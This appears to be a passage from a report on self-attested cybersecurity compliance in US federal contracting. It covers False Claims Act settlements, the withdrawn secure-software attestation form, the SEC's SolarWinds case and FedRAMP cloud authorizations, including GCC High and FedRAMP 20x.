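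The Georgia Tech case is about what the university's score covered, and there is no assessed score to compare with it. In December 2020 the university filed a score of 98 for its whole campus. According to the complaint, the university had no campus-wide computer system, only hundreds of separate systems, including one in nearly every research laboratory. The compliance team had scored a model security plan, which described a laboratory using all of the university's standard tools. The official who filed the score testified that it was for a "fictitious" environment. The university's security chief at the time testified that nearly every laboratory's plan departed from the model.

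The complaint focuses on the Astrolavos Lab, which did cyber-defense research for the Air Force and for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The government alleged that the lab had no security plan until February 2020 and that it ran no antivirus software until December 2021 because the professor in charge objected. Former employees compared researchers who brought in large contracts to "star quarterbacks" whom nobody wanted to overrule. A senior contracting manager testified that she had warned colleagues a campus score would mislead the government.

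Two members of the university's cybersecurity team discovered the missing antivirus software in late 2021 and reported it to that manager, who suspended billing on the contract. The laboratory installed the software within days. The two sued in July 2022, and the government joined the suit in February 2024. In September 2025 the university's contracting arm, Georgia Tech Research Corporation, settled for $875,000, of which the two whistleblowers received $201,250. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, the corporation "strictly denies" the allegations. The complaint quotes sworn testimony and internal emails at length, which makes it more informative than a press release, but the government's lawyers chose the quotations and no court tested them. Nobody scored the laboratory, so its real score might have been anywhere on the scale.

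### Cases that did not need a breach

None of these three cases depended on stolen data. When Georgia Tech objected that no information had leaked, the government answered that the false statements were themselves the wrong, according to Holland & Knight (2024). Brenna Jenny, a senior Justice Department official, said in January 2026 that such cases are "not about data breaches" but "premised on misrepresentations".

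In July 2025, Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that between 2016 and 2023 it sold federal agencies machines whose software had security vulnerabilities, and that it falsely claimed to follow international and NIST cybersecurity standards. In the settlement agreement, quoted by Hogan Lovells (2026), the government called the claims false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred". A former Illumina director had filed the suit. The case concerns a product rather than a contractor's own network, so it extends the same reasoning to a much larger group of vendors.

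Raytheon and Nightwing paid $8.4 million in May 2025 to settle False Claims Act allegations. According to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*, Raytheon used an internal development system without a security plan for work on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts. Nightwing was part of the settlement because it acquired the business after the alleged conduct ended in 2021, so an acquirer can inherit liability for false claims it had no part in making. Raytheon's former director of engineering received $1,512,000 of the settlement.

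Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 in a settlement that the government announced on September 1, 2026, seven weeks after the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC. The government alleged that two of the company's networks, Grey and Gold, did not meet NIST SP 800-171 between April 2020 and December 2023. The company admitted nothing. A former employee sued in March 2022, and the government took up the cybersecurity part of her complaint but declined the rest. Nixon Peabody (2026) points out that the alleged conduct came before any CMMC verification requirement.

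### How the cases came to light

Arnold & Porter's *School's Back in Session* (2025) counts Georgia Tech's settlement as the fourteenth under the initiative. Settlements with Swiss Automation, LOGZONE and Honeywell bring the total to 17. The table groups the settlements by how the government first learned of each matter. It draws on Justice Department releases and on case notes by Hogan Lovells, Mayer Brown and Arnold & Porter, and excludes settlements over electronic health record software.

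| Trigger | Settlements (year, sum in millions) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower suit | Insight Global (2024, $2.7); Guidehouse and Nan McKay (2024, $11.3); Penn State (2024, $1.25); MORSECORP (2025, $4.6); Raytheon and Nightwing (2025, $8.4); Illumina (2025, $9.8); Georgia Tech (2025, $0.88); Swiss Automation (2025, $0.42); Honeywell Aerospace (2026, $2.04) | $41.4 million |
| Government assessment or inquiry | Health Net Federal Services and Centene (2025, $11.2); LOGZONE (2026, $0.51) | $11.7 million |
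| Company's own disclosure | Verizon (2023, $4.0); ASRC Federal (2024, $0.3); Aero Turbine and Gallant (2025, $1.75) | $6.1 million |
| Not classified | A medical contractor in Iraq (2022, just under $1.0); Jelly Bean (2023, $0.29); Hill Associates (2025, almost $15) | About $16 million |

Hogan Lovells counts more, with 16 settlements totaling over $80 million by the end of 2025. It probably includes a $7.6 million settlement with Cleveland Clinic, which Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) describes as mainly about foreign research funding.

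Nine of the fourteen classified cases came from whistleblowers, most of whom held jobs that let them see directly how actual security differed from what was claimed. Besides MORSECORP's head of security and the Georgia Tech team, they include the former chief information officer of Penn State's research laboratory and a former quality-control manager at Swiss Automation, which machines precision parts.

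Companies that came forward settled on better terms. ASRC Federal, a Medicare contractor, told the government about a breach at its subcontractor within an hour of hearing about it. It paid only restitution, with no damages multiplier, according to Arnold & Porter's *An Update on DOJ’s Civil Cyber Fraud Initiative* (2025). Aero Turbine and its private equity owner, Gallant, disclosed their own violations, and Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act* (2026) puts their multiplier at about 1.5. Verizon also received credit for cooperating, but the Justice Department did not reveal how much (Arnold & Porter, 2023).

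These cases prove that large overclaims happen but, like court cases generally, not how often. Whistleblowers' lawyers and government officials will both prefer to take on a case with a 280-point gap between the claimed and actual scores over one with an 11-point gap. Even if thousands of companies had claimed 110 when they deserved 99, none would appear in the settlements.

The Honeywell suit took more than four years to settle and the Georgia Tech suit more than three, so the public cases concern claims made years ago. The lawyer who brought the Georgia Tech and Penn State suits said in 2025 that her firm alone had more than a dozen similar cases under seal.

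Few defendants admit anything. MORSECORP accepted a list of facts, and Arnold & Porter (2024) reports that Guidehouse and Nan McKay accepted responsibility for the conduct described in their agreements without admitting liability. The other agreements typically record allegations, sometimes in very little detail. *NIST SP Standards Strike Again* (Lollar, 2025) notes that the Swiss Automation agreement does not identify a single missing control, so a reader cannot tell how many the company lacked.

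Settlement amounts are also a poor guide to the size of the overclaim. LOGZONE overclaimed by more than MORSECORP but had much smaller contracts and paid about a ninth as much.

### Contractors' defenses and the government's replies

Georgia Tech went further than any other defendant in contesting one of these cases, filing a 63-page motion to dismiss in October 2024. The parties entered mediation and settled before the judge ruled, so the arguments on both sides remain unresolved.

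The university first argued that the rules did not apply because the laboratory did fundamental research, meaning work intended for open publication, and held no controlled unclassified information (CUI). The government replied that the university was relying on selected documents from outside the complaint, which a judge should not consider at that stage, and that the contracts imposed the requirements anyway. The university's defense depends on the facts of each contract and would not help a manufacturer that stores missile drawings.

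The university also denied that its invoices were false, arguing that nobody had expressly certified compliance with the cybersecurity clauses when asking for payment. The government pointed to the general certification on each invoice and to the score, which the university had to post to win the contracts. As evidence of knowledge, the government had the manager's emails from December 2021, in which she stopped the billing because invoices sent during a known violation "could be considered a false claim".

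The closest argument was over materiality. According to Crowell & Moring's *From Yellow Jackets to Red Flags* (2025), the university argued that the Pentagon never asked about its controls, never tried to verify the score and kept paying after it learned of the alleged violations. The government answered that "common sense alone" showed the requirements were material, since it was paying the laboratory to study cyberattacks. It added that contracting officers may not lawfully award most such contracts unless the bidder has posted a score, and that DARPA had formally threatened to terminate one of the contracts over the violations.

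The government weakened its position by paying the university after joining the whistleblowers' suit. It joined on February 19, 2024, and the Pentagon paid in full an invoice the university sent on April 24. DARPA's threat came on August 8, two weeks before the complaint. The government could fairly reply that the laboratory had installed antivirus software long before 2024, and that an allegation under investigation is different from a known violation. The rule requiring bidders to have a current score on file gives the government limited help. Contractors in CyberSheath's 2022 survey reported an average score of about −25, and if a low score did not prevent an award, a defendant can argue that the difference between a low and a high score did not influence payment. The government's best answer is a 2022 Pentagon memo warning that failure to implement the controls, or to have plans for the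 missing ones, may be a material breach of contract.

The loss is disputed in a similar way. The complaint alleged that the Pentagon received something of "diminished or no value". Hogan Lovells infers from the small settlements that the government accepts it received something of value, and compares Georgia Tech's $875,000 settlement with $1.6 billion in government contracts. That comparison exaggerates the point, because the complaint sought damages on only two contracts. Invoices during the period at issue came to $19.5 million, so the settlement was about 4.5 percent of the amount invoiced. LOGZONE, which settled without a public court fight, paid 74 percent of what it had received.

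Crowell & Moring concludes that fighting the case probably reduced the amount Georgia Tech paid, and that the complaint was at some risk of dismissal. This is plausible, but law firms that defend contractors have an interest in recommending a defense, and one case is limited evidence. The absence of a breach may also have reduced the amount.

### Whether the penalties deter

LOGZONE's figures allow a rough test of whether a small contractor has a financial reason to be honest. The test needs two assumptions that do not come from the company's accounts. The first is that full compliance costs $150,000 a year, or $587,500 over the 47 months of alleged false billing. That is close to $594,000, the top of the Small Business Administration's estimate of compliance costs for a small firm. The second is that 15 percent of the $682,193 in receipts, about $102,000, remained after the ordinary costs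 of the work.

| Choice | Margin on the work | Compliance or settlement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the controls | $102,000 | −$587,500 | −$485,500 |
| Overclaim and get caught | $102,000 | −$507,000 | −$405,000 |
| Overclaim and escape | $102,000 | $0 | $102,000 |
| Do not bid | $0 | $0 | $0 |

On these numbers, overclaiming costs less than complying even if the company is certain to be caught. But a company that cannot afford the controls can also decline the work, and overclaiming is more profitable on average than declining only if the chance of paying the settlement is below about 20 percent ($102,000 divided by $507,000).

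The actual chance that a false claim will be caught is unknown. By the time of the Pentagon's 2024 rule, its own assessors had checked at most about 4 percent of the medium and large companies due for an outside assessment. Whistleblowers raise the odds, but nobody has measured by how much.

The calculation is incomplete, mainly because it charges the whole cost of compliance to two contracts, although LOGZONE also serves other parts of the government. A company that spread the same $587,500 over ten times as much work would charge only $58,750 to these contracts and could comply while still making a profit of about $43,000. Companies with little defense work therefore have the strongest incentive to overstate their compliance.

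The table also understates the cost of being caught. A company that settles still has to install the controls if it wants to continue government work, and it pays its own lawyers. The Honeywell and Georgia Tech agreements forbid charging the cost of the case to other government contracts, and they leave open criminal charges and a ban on future federal work. For a company that depends on government contracts, such a ban could cost far more than the settlement. The table also leaves out the harm from stolen information, which would fall mostly on the government.

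Larger companies are probably also more likely to get caught. Raytheon had a director of engineering who could check the company's network against its obligations, and MORSECORP had a head of security. At a 40-person company where the owner files the score and a part-time IT manager runs the server, there may be nobody else who knows the score is wrong.

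## The federal attestation form for secure software

Starting in 2024, software makers that sold to US agencies had to attest to how they developed their code, much as defense contractors attest to the security of their networks. They could submit one standard form for many agencies. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew the requirement 22 months after the form came out.

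### From SolarWinds to a signature

In the 2020 Sunburst attack, hackers working for a foreign state got into many government and company systems by compromising Orion, a software platform made by SolarWinds, according to Inside Privacy's *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses SolarWinds Litigation*. The safety of customers who had installed Orion depended on how well SolarWinds protected its development systems, which the customers could not inspect.

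President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021, partly in response. The order directed NIST to write guidance on secure development, and NIST produced the Secure Software Development Framework, which agencies reportedly struggled to apply to self-attestation.

In September 2022 OMB made the guidance binding on agencies. *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*, a memo from its director (Young, 2022), required them to use only software whose producers could attest to following the practices. Agencies had 270 days to collect attestations for critical software, which includes programs that run with special privileges or control access to data, and a year for all other software. On June 9, 2023, two days before the first deadline, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, still had no final form. *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023) reset the two deadlines to three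 and six months after OMB approved a form.

CISA released the form on March 11, 2024, and a week later opened an online repository for completed forms, which it announced in *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024). Agencies had until June 8 to collect attestations for critical software. They did not have to use CISA's form, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

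### What the officer signed

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, published its copy of the final form as *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024). The signer is the chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company. He or she attests that the company "presently makes consistent use" of four groups of practices:

- It protects the systems on which it builds software, for example by separating them, logging access, requiring multifactor authentication and watching for attacks.
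- It makes a good-faith effort to secure its own code and outside components, using automated tools or something comparable.
- It keeps records of where its code and components came from, known as provenance.
- It checks for vulnerabilities before each release, has a process for dealing with them, and accepts reports from outsiders.

The company had to attach evidence only if an agency asked for it, such as the output of security tools or a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. The Department of Homeland Security assumed that vendors would have such records anyway. In an April notice in the Federal Register (2023), it estimated that completing a form would take a quality analyst three hours and a chief information security officer 20 minutes. It took the three-hour figure from a different form, about telecommunications equipment. The estimate may be fair for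 a company with one product and good records, but it looks too low for the 30-year-old build system that one workshop panelist had tried to document.

A willfully false answer could violate a criminal law on false statements and might also bring liability under the False Claims Act. But CISA's revisions to the form made a false statement harder to prove. After receiving 110 comments on its first draft, CISA added the phrase "to the best of my knowledge", one of the changes listed in the Federal Register's *Secure Software Self-Attestation Common Form* (2023). It loosened the wording again between the November 2023 draft (*Secure Software Development Attestation Form*) and the final version.

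| Point | November 2023 draft | Final form, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Chief executive or chief operating officer | Chief executive or a designated employee |
| Provenance | The company maintains it | The company maintains it "to the greatest extent feasible" |
| Outside components built into the product | In scope, unless free and public | Out of scope, though the company must manage their risks |
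| When to notify agencies | When it no longer meets any one element | When it stops making consistent use of the practices |
| Extra evidence | Instructions told vendors that agencies might ask for it | Instructions mention only agency-specific additions |

Some of the later changes matched requests from an industry coalition, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*. Several are reasonable, since no company can trace every line of old code, but they make the claim difficult to test. An auditor can show that a build server lacks multifactor authentication, but would struggle to prove that a company could feasibly have recorded more about its code's origins. The form also includes no score, so a buyer cannot tell a vendor that barely qualifies from one that does everything well.

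The attestation covered future versions of the product until the vendor told agencies otherwise. A company whose practices slipped therefore had to notice the problem and report itself.

### Vendors that did not sign

Instead of signing the form, a vendor could check a box and attach an outside assessment covering every element of the form. The assessor had to hold a FedRAMP certification or have an agency's written approval. An agency could require an outside assessment for critical software.

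A vendor that could not attest to every practice had to list the missing ones, describe how it was reducing the risk, and submit a plan with dates for fixing them. The agency had to stop using the software unless it found these responses satisfactory and obtained an extension or waiver from OMB.

CISA seems to have expected many such cases. Its November 2023 notice estimated that 16,688 producers would submit forms and that 14,105 of them, about 85 percent, would write plans. These were paperwork estimates, and the notice gave no basis for the second number. But if officials thought that most vendors fell short, a large number of forms attesting full compliance should have worried them.

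The best public evidence about the forms comes from the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), a federal agency that insures private pensions. *PBGC's Software Self-Attestation Efforts Need Improvement*, an August 2025 report by its inspector general, identified 26 attestations in the agency's files and CISA's repository, 16 of which vendors had not completed as instructed. Attestations for another 22 critical products were still outstanding. PBGC staff had reviewed the forms for completeness but missed most of the faults, although under the form's instructions, agencies were not supposed to accept incomplete ones.

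Two producers admitted they could not attest to everything. One sent a plan but did not describe how it was limiting the risk in the meantime, and the other sent neither a plan nor a description. PBGC kept using both products. Its officials said a small agency lacks the leverage to make software producers comply, and that they were waiting for OMB's guidance on extensions and waivers. They also planned to accept the risk of the missing attestations.

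Two admissions are far fewer than CISA's estimate would suggest. Vendors may have been in better shape than CISA thought, or they may have judged their own compliance too generously. Some vendors behind the 22 missing forms may also have been unable to sign and not replied. The audit results don't show how far each explanation applies, because the auditors checked whether vendors had filled in the forms properly, not whether the claims were true or how the vendors developed their software.

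The audit also covered only one small agency. But a vendor could send the same form to every agency, so faulty forms probably reached other buyers. CISA could have counted them all, but it lists its repository as non-public. The government published neither a total nor an error rate, so the program's accuracy is not publicly known.

### The plan to check the forms

The Biden administration planned to produce one. On January 16, 2025, four days before leaving office, the president signed Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated reason was that some providers commit to security practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities in their software".

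Under the order, new contract language would require vendors to send CISA their attestations in machine-readable form, with supporting records and a list of their civilian agency customers. CISA would check every form for completeness, continuously validate a sample of the complete forms against the records, and give vendors a chance to respond to a negative finding. The National Cyber Director would publish the results and name the vendors, and was "encouraged" to refer failures to the Attorney General.

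Depending on how CISA drew the sample, this could have given the public an error rate for self-attested software security. A random sample would have been best, but the order did not specify one. The check would also have been fairly shallow, since CISA would have read "high-level" records supplied by the vendor rather than inspecting the vendor's systems. Even so, vendors would have had to consider that CISA might check their attestations.

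CISA never began the checks. Under the order's combined deadlines, it would have started no earlier than mid-July 2025, but on June 6 President Trump signed Executive Order 14306, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), which removed the whole passage.

Readers of President Trump's order disagreed about how much it had removed. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) described the order as ending the duty to attest. The law firm Wiley, in *President Trump's Cyber Mandate*, concluded that agencies still had to collect attestations and that only central submission and validation had ended. Wiley's reading fits the documents better, because the duty came from OMB's memos, which stayed in force. On that reading, agencies had to collect attestations for the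 next seven months even though no one planned to check them.

### The withdrawal and the arguments over it

On January 23, 2026, OMB rescinded both memos. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, its new director, Vought (2026), called the attestation process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also argued that it kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and did not account for insecure hardware.

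Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set assurance policies that match their own risks. They may keep using the attestation form and may write contracts that require a vendor to supply a current software bill of materials on request. Vought also pointed them to guidance on a similar list for hardware.

Vought was right that the process was unproven, since nobody had published evidence that the signed attestations were true or that signing them made software safer. The previous June, however, his own administration had canceled the checks that might have supplied that evidence.

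The evidence on the form's burden is mixed. CISA estimated the total cost to the public at $13.3 million, or roughly $800 per producer, which covers the paperwork but not the security practices. Steve Lipner, who runs the industry group SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that he did not find the attestation "especially burdensome". His main complaint was that it covered only part of NIST's framework. He reasoned that any organization with a mature security program would meet the requirements anyway, but this may not hold for a small company without one.

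The argument about tailoring is weaker than it looks because the 2022 memo already let agencies demand an outside assessment, a bill of materials or other records for products that worried them. Withdrawing the memo gave them few new powers and removed the minimum that every vendor had to meet. A large department can negotiate its own terms, but PBGC could not get complete forms even with a government-wide rule behind it. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) expects agencies' requirements to diverge, and if they do, vendors may also come to regret the change. OMB could have added hardware without dropping software.

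The better argument for withdrawing the form is how agencies used it. PBGC's staff spent time chasing, storing and reviewing attestations, but the agency kept using the products regardless of what vendors submitted. A requirement run that way costs money and may give buyers false comfort, which is a reason to either enforce the form or drop it. OMB dropped it, and the main loss is probably the common list of practices signed by a company officer, which would have been useful to an investigator after a breach.

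### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

On October 30, 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what public companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, over the company's claims about its own security. It was the first time the SEC had sued an individual over a cybersecurity incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*.

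The SEC's case centered on SolarWinds's Security Statement, a public description of its security practices. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds and Brown lied about those practices and the risks the company faced, including "multiple successful intrusions against Orion". Unlike a signed federal form, the statement was not addressed to any particular buyer. The SEC sued on behalf of investors, so an agency that had bought Orion because of the statement would have had to bring its own case.

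Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled on the defendants' motion to dismiss in July 2024. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would break the law. According to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, he let the fraud claims over the Security Statement proceed and found that the SEC had adequately alleged fraudulent intent on Brown's part. He dismissed most of the other claims. He ruled that the company's other public statements before the attack were "puffery", meaning boasts too general for an investor to rely on, that its reports to investors in December 2020 were not misleading, and that the law on accounting controls did not extend to cybersecurity.

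This ruling gives vendors a reason to be vague about their security practices. A company can face a fraud claim if it describes its practices in detail and gets the details wrong, but probably not for merely saying that it takes security seriously. Buyers need those details, and the federal form required some of them.

The SEC and the defendants told the judge in July 2025 that they had agreed on a settlement in principle, which the SEC's commissioners still had to approve. On November 20 the SEC instead dropped the case with prejudice, so it cannot sue again over the same conduct, and the defendants gave up only their right to make claims against the government, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). In the *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), the SEC cited its own discretion and said the decision did not necessarily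 reflect its position on other cases. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the two sides did not explain what had changed since July.

SolarWinds called the outcome of the SEC's lawsuit a "vindication" (Sivesind, 2025, *The Sun Sets on the SolarWinds Lawsuit by the SEC*). It was a victory for the company, but no court decided whether the Security Statement was accurate.

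## FedRAMP cloud authorizations

Federal agencies require more than a cloud vendor's signed assurance of security. The Obama administration created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in the early 2010s to vet cloud services once for the whole government. A provider has to describe its security at length, pay an outside firm to test it and persuade officials to accept the results.

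### From security plan to authorization

FedRAMP has traditionally sorted services into Low, Moderate and High levels based on how sensitive their data is. The provider picks a level and writes a system security plan, often 800 pages or more, that describes how the service meets each control. At this point the plan is still a self-attestation.

The provider then hires and pays an assessor that FedRAMP has approved. The assessor tests the controls, reports what is missing and recommends whether the government should authorize the service. An official at a sponsoring agency reads the file and decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk. If so, the official issues an authorization to operate, and FedRAMP's office reviews the file before listing the service as authorized.

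Other agencies can then reuse the file. Each agency makes its own authorization decision, but FedRAMP presumes that a completed assessment is adequate for other agencies to use. The provider sends regular reports on vulnerabilities and incidents, and an assessor reviews the service again every year.

| Who | What they contribute | What they mostly rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The security plan | Its own knowledge of the service |
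| Assessor | Test results and a recommendation | The plan, tests and demonstrations |
| Sponsoring agency | The first authorization to operate | The assessor's report |
| FedRAMP office | A review and a public listing | The file and the provider's answers |
| Later agencies | Their own authorizations | The earlier approvals |

Only the provider and the assessor usually examine the service itself. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, in most cases sponsoring officials rely on the assessor to make complete recommendations and to oversee the assessment for them.

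There is little public evidence on whether vendors' security packages accurately describe their systems. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, GAO found around 2020 that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor, and FedRAMP went on to authorize many of the packages despite missing details. That finding concerns how carefully officials read the packages, not whether the packages were accurate. No agency appears to have published a retest of a random sample of authorized services.

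### Microsoft's GCC High

In March 2026, ProPublica published the fullest account of a single authorization, that of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. The Justice Department sponsored the service, authorized it in early 2020 after an outside assessment and its own evaluation, and soon began using it. FedRAMP's office received the file in April 2020.

FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data travels between its servers and where the company encrypts it. The program requires encryption in transit, which reviewers cannot confirm without knowing the route. To make the task easier, they asked about the email service first. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where encryption begins and ends. In October 2023, after 18 technical sessions and 480 hours of review, FedRAMP's interim director ended the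 review and told Microsoft it would have to start over.

A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which finished reviewing only two of GCC High's many services. The team found basic problems in how Microsoft scanned for and fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized the service anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions, and warned of unknown risks in a cover report. Its reviewers had concluded that a refusal would affect the agencies already using GCC High.

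Microsoft disputes this account. Lorimer (2026), in *Built on Trust*, a post by one of its vice presidents, called the reporting flawed and said that GCC High had passed a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review" by agencies, assessors and FedRAMP. Lorimer correctly added that authorizations routinely include a list of problems still to fix, but did not address the reviewers' finding or how many services they had examined. John Bergin, the company's main contact with FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the program had never set a standard for the diagrams, so "there was always something missing". His complaint is reasonable, though former reviewers said they had sent a template and that Amazon and Google routinely supplied the same detail.

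The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High. It said the program's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. A 2024 White House memo had described a more demanding role for FedRAMP, as an expert program able to validate providers' claims.

ProPublica relied on anonymous former reviewers and on internal emails, minutes and the review team's summary. Its reporting establishes that FedRAMP authorized a service whose security plan its own reviewers could not confirm, but does not prove that GCC High is insecure or that Microsoft's plan was false. An agency that did not read the cover report and took the authorization as proof of compliance would have been mistaken.

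The number of reviews also made the process look stronger than it was. Other agencies took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that GCC High met the standard, and FedRAMP later cited those agencies' use of the product as a reason to approve it. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the assessors it had approved. But a former reviewer said that both assessors Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and then Kratos, had privately told FedRAMP that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed. FedRAMP encouraged such private warnings because it knew that assessors might not criticize a paying client in an official report. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says its talks with FedRAMP were not back-channeling.

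Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain GCC High, although the Justice Department barred people who were not US citizens from such work without a waiver. The company acknowledges that the security plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, but says it told officials about them before 2020. It has since ended the practice. A Justice Department employee said the department learned of the arrangement from ProPublica's reporting. By then, an outside assessor, the department and FedRAMP had all reviewed the service.

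FedRAMP's budget fell from $22 million to $11 million in fiscal 2025, and its staff was down to 28, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). In the same year it issued a record 144 authorizations. If reviewers spent 480 hours on each, as they did on GCC High before giving up, 144 reviews would take about 69,000 hours. Twenty-eight people working 1,800 hours a year have about 50,000 hours, even if they do nothing else. Most services are far simpler than Office 365, but a staff of this size has to accept much of what is in the files without checking it.

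### "FedRAMP Moderate equivalent"

The dispute over GCC High also affected defense contractors. A contractor that keeps controlled unclassified information (CUI) in an outside provider's cloud must ensure that the service meets FedRAMP's Moderate standard or an equivalent one. The contract clause did not explain how to prove equivalence, so a provider could assert it and the contractor could repeat the assertion. Some contractors, such as MORSECORP with its email provider, did not obtain even an assertion.

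Microsoft marketed GCC High to defense companies, including Boeing, as meeting the Pentagon's requirements while FedRAMP was still reviewing it. When the review stalled, some contractors worried that they were out of compliance, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask what was happening.

In a December 2023 memo, the Defense Department made its requirements for equivalence much stricter. A service without a FedRAMP authorization now needs evidence from an approved assessor that it meets every control in the Moderate standard. In one respect, the requirements exceed those for authorization, because a plan to fix a missing control later does not count, whereas an authorized service can carry such plans for years.

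The memo replaced a self-attestation with a third-party assessment, but the provider still hires the assessor. That change would only partly have fixed a case like GCC High, where the assessors reportedly struggled to get information. GCC High's authorization in December 2024 settled the contractors' legal problem, because an authorized service does not have to show equivalence. It did not answer the reviewers' questions about encryption.

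### A criminal case over alleged false controls

The GCC High reviewers mainly complained of missing information, but in another case prosecutors allege that a manager supplied false information. In December 2025 a federal grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a Virginia contractor, on charges of wire fraud, major government fraud and obstructing federal audits, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025). ProPublica identified her former employer as Accenture, which faces no charges and says it reported the matter to the government. Hillmer has pleaded not guilty.

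Hillmer was responsible for the assessments and authorizations of a cloud platform that the Army and other agencies used. The security plans described multifactor authentication, automated account management, continuous monitoring and incident response as "fully implemented", which prosecutors in *United States v. Hillmer* say was false. They also say that a colleague repeatedly warned Hillmer and that an outside firm told her more than 100 controls and other requirements were not properly in place. That firm was Kratos, which also assessed GCC High. The allegations cover March 2020 to November 2021 and are set out in a June 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

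Prosecutors also allege that Hillmer hid faults from the assessors in 2020 and 2021, told others to conceal the system's true state during tests and demonstrations, and used outdated diagrams of the platform in presentations. If so, the assessors examined a version of the platform that the provider had prepared for them. The government says the company's internal spreadsheets tracked which controls were in place, which gave it better information than the assessors had.

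Hillmer faces up to 20 years in prison for wire fraud alone, and prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, unlike in a civil False Claims Act suit. She asked the court to make prosecutors list every statement they allege was false. They had named five groups of controls, which her lawyers said contained about 67 individual controls. On June 17, 2026, the judge refused, finding that the indictment and the evidence already disclosed were enough for Hillmer to prepare a defense. No trial jury has yet heard the evidence.

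### FedRAMP 20x

In March 2025 FedRAMP began a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written security plan with automated checks. Providers now show that they achieve outcomes called Key Security Indicators, such as managing accounts automatically, restricting network traffic and logging changes.

Multifactor authentication shows how 20x differs from the older process, Rev5. Under Rev5, a provider wrote that all its staff used hardware tokens to log in, and an assessor might check a sample of accounts and some screenshots. Under 20x, the provider could write a script that lists every account in the login system, counts those without a token, compares the count with the provider's goal and saves the result in a format that agencies' software can read. In the pilot for Moderate services, providers had to run such checks at least every three days and treat a failure as a security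 vulnerability.

FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* (2025), the rules for the second pilot, made it the assessor's main job to evaluate whether the provider's checks worked and covered all the listed systems. Assessors could not rely on screenshots or other static output except to test the process that produced it. They also could not recommend for or against authorization, which FedRAMP decided itself.

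Some of the new rules make the assessor less independent. In the pilot, FedRAMP waived an accreditation requirement so that assessors could advise the providers they were assessing, as long as this did not compromise their objectivity. The current rules no longer require a separate assessment report, according to FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026). Instead, the provider includes the findings in its own records and puts the assessor's summary, including any failures or disputes, in its package. This would give providers more opportunity to play down bad findings.

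FedRAMP also sets few fixed thresholds. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* calls the guidance "intentionally vague" because cloud services differ so much. That spares providers pointless work, but it makes it harder to define what counts as an overclaim. If one provider aims to fix serious vulnerabilities within three days and another within 60, both can truthfully report that they met their goals, so an agency has to read the goals as well as the results.

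#### Pilot results

FedRAMP first tried the method on services at the Low level, and reports that 12 of 26 submissions received an initial authorization. In the second pilot, at the Moderate level, it reports that 8 of 14 did. More authorizations followed in both pilots. These proportions do not measure how many providers made false claims, because a submission could also fail to qualify at first if it was incomplete or hard to follow. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* describes submissions ranging from "extremely high quality" to "terribly confusing".

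Participants in the second pilot were also not typical. FedRAMP limited it to companies that had passed the first pilot, priority AI services, and makers of tools for sharing compliance evidence. FedRAMP (2026) reported that automated checks fitted into providers' existing tools and that participants no longer had to rush to finish paperwork before an audit, but assessors were unsure how deeply to test and how much of a service to cover. Its recap also does not give the number of automated results that assessors found to be wrong, which would be the most useful figure for judging accuracy.

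#### Where it stands in late 2026

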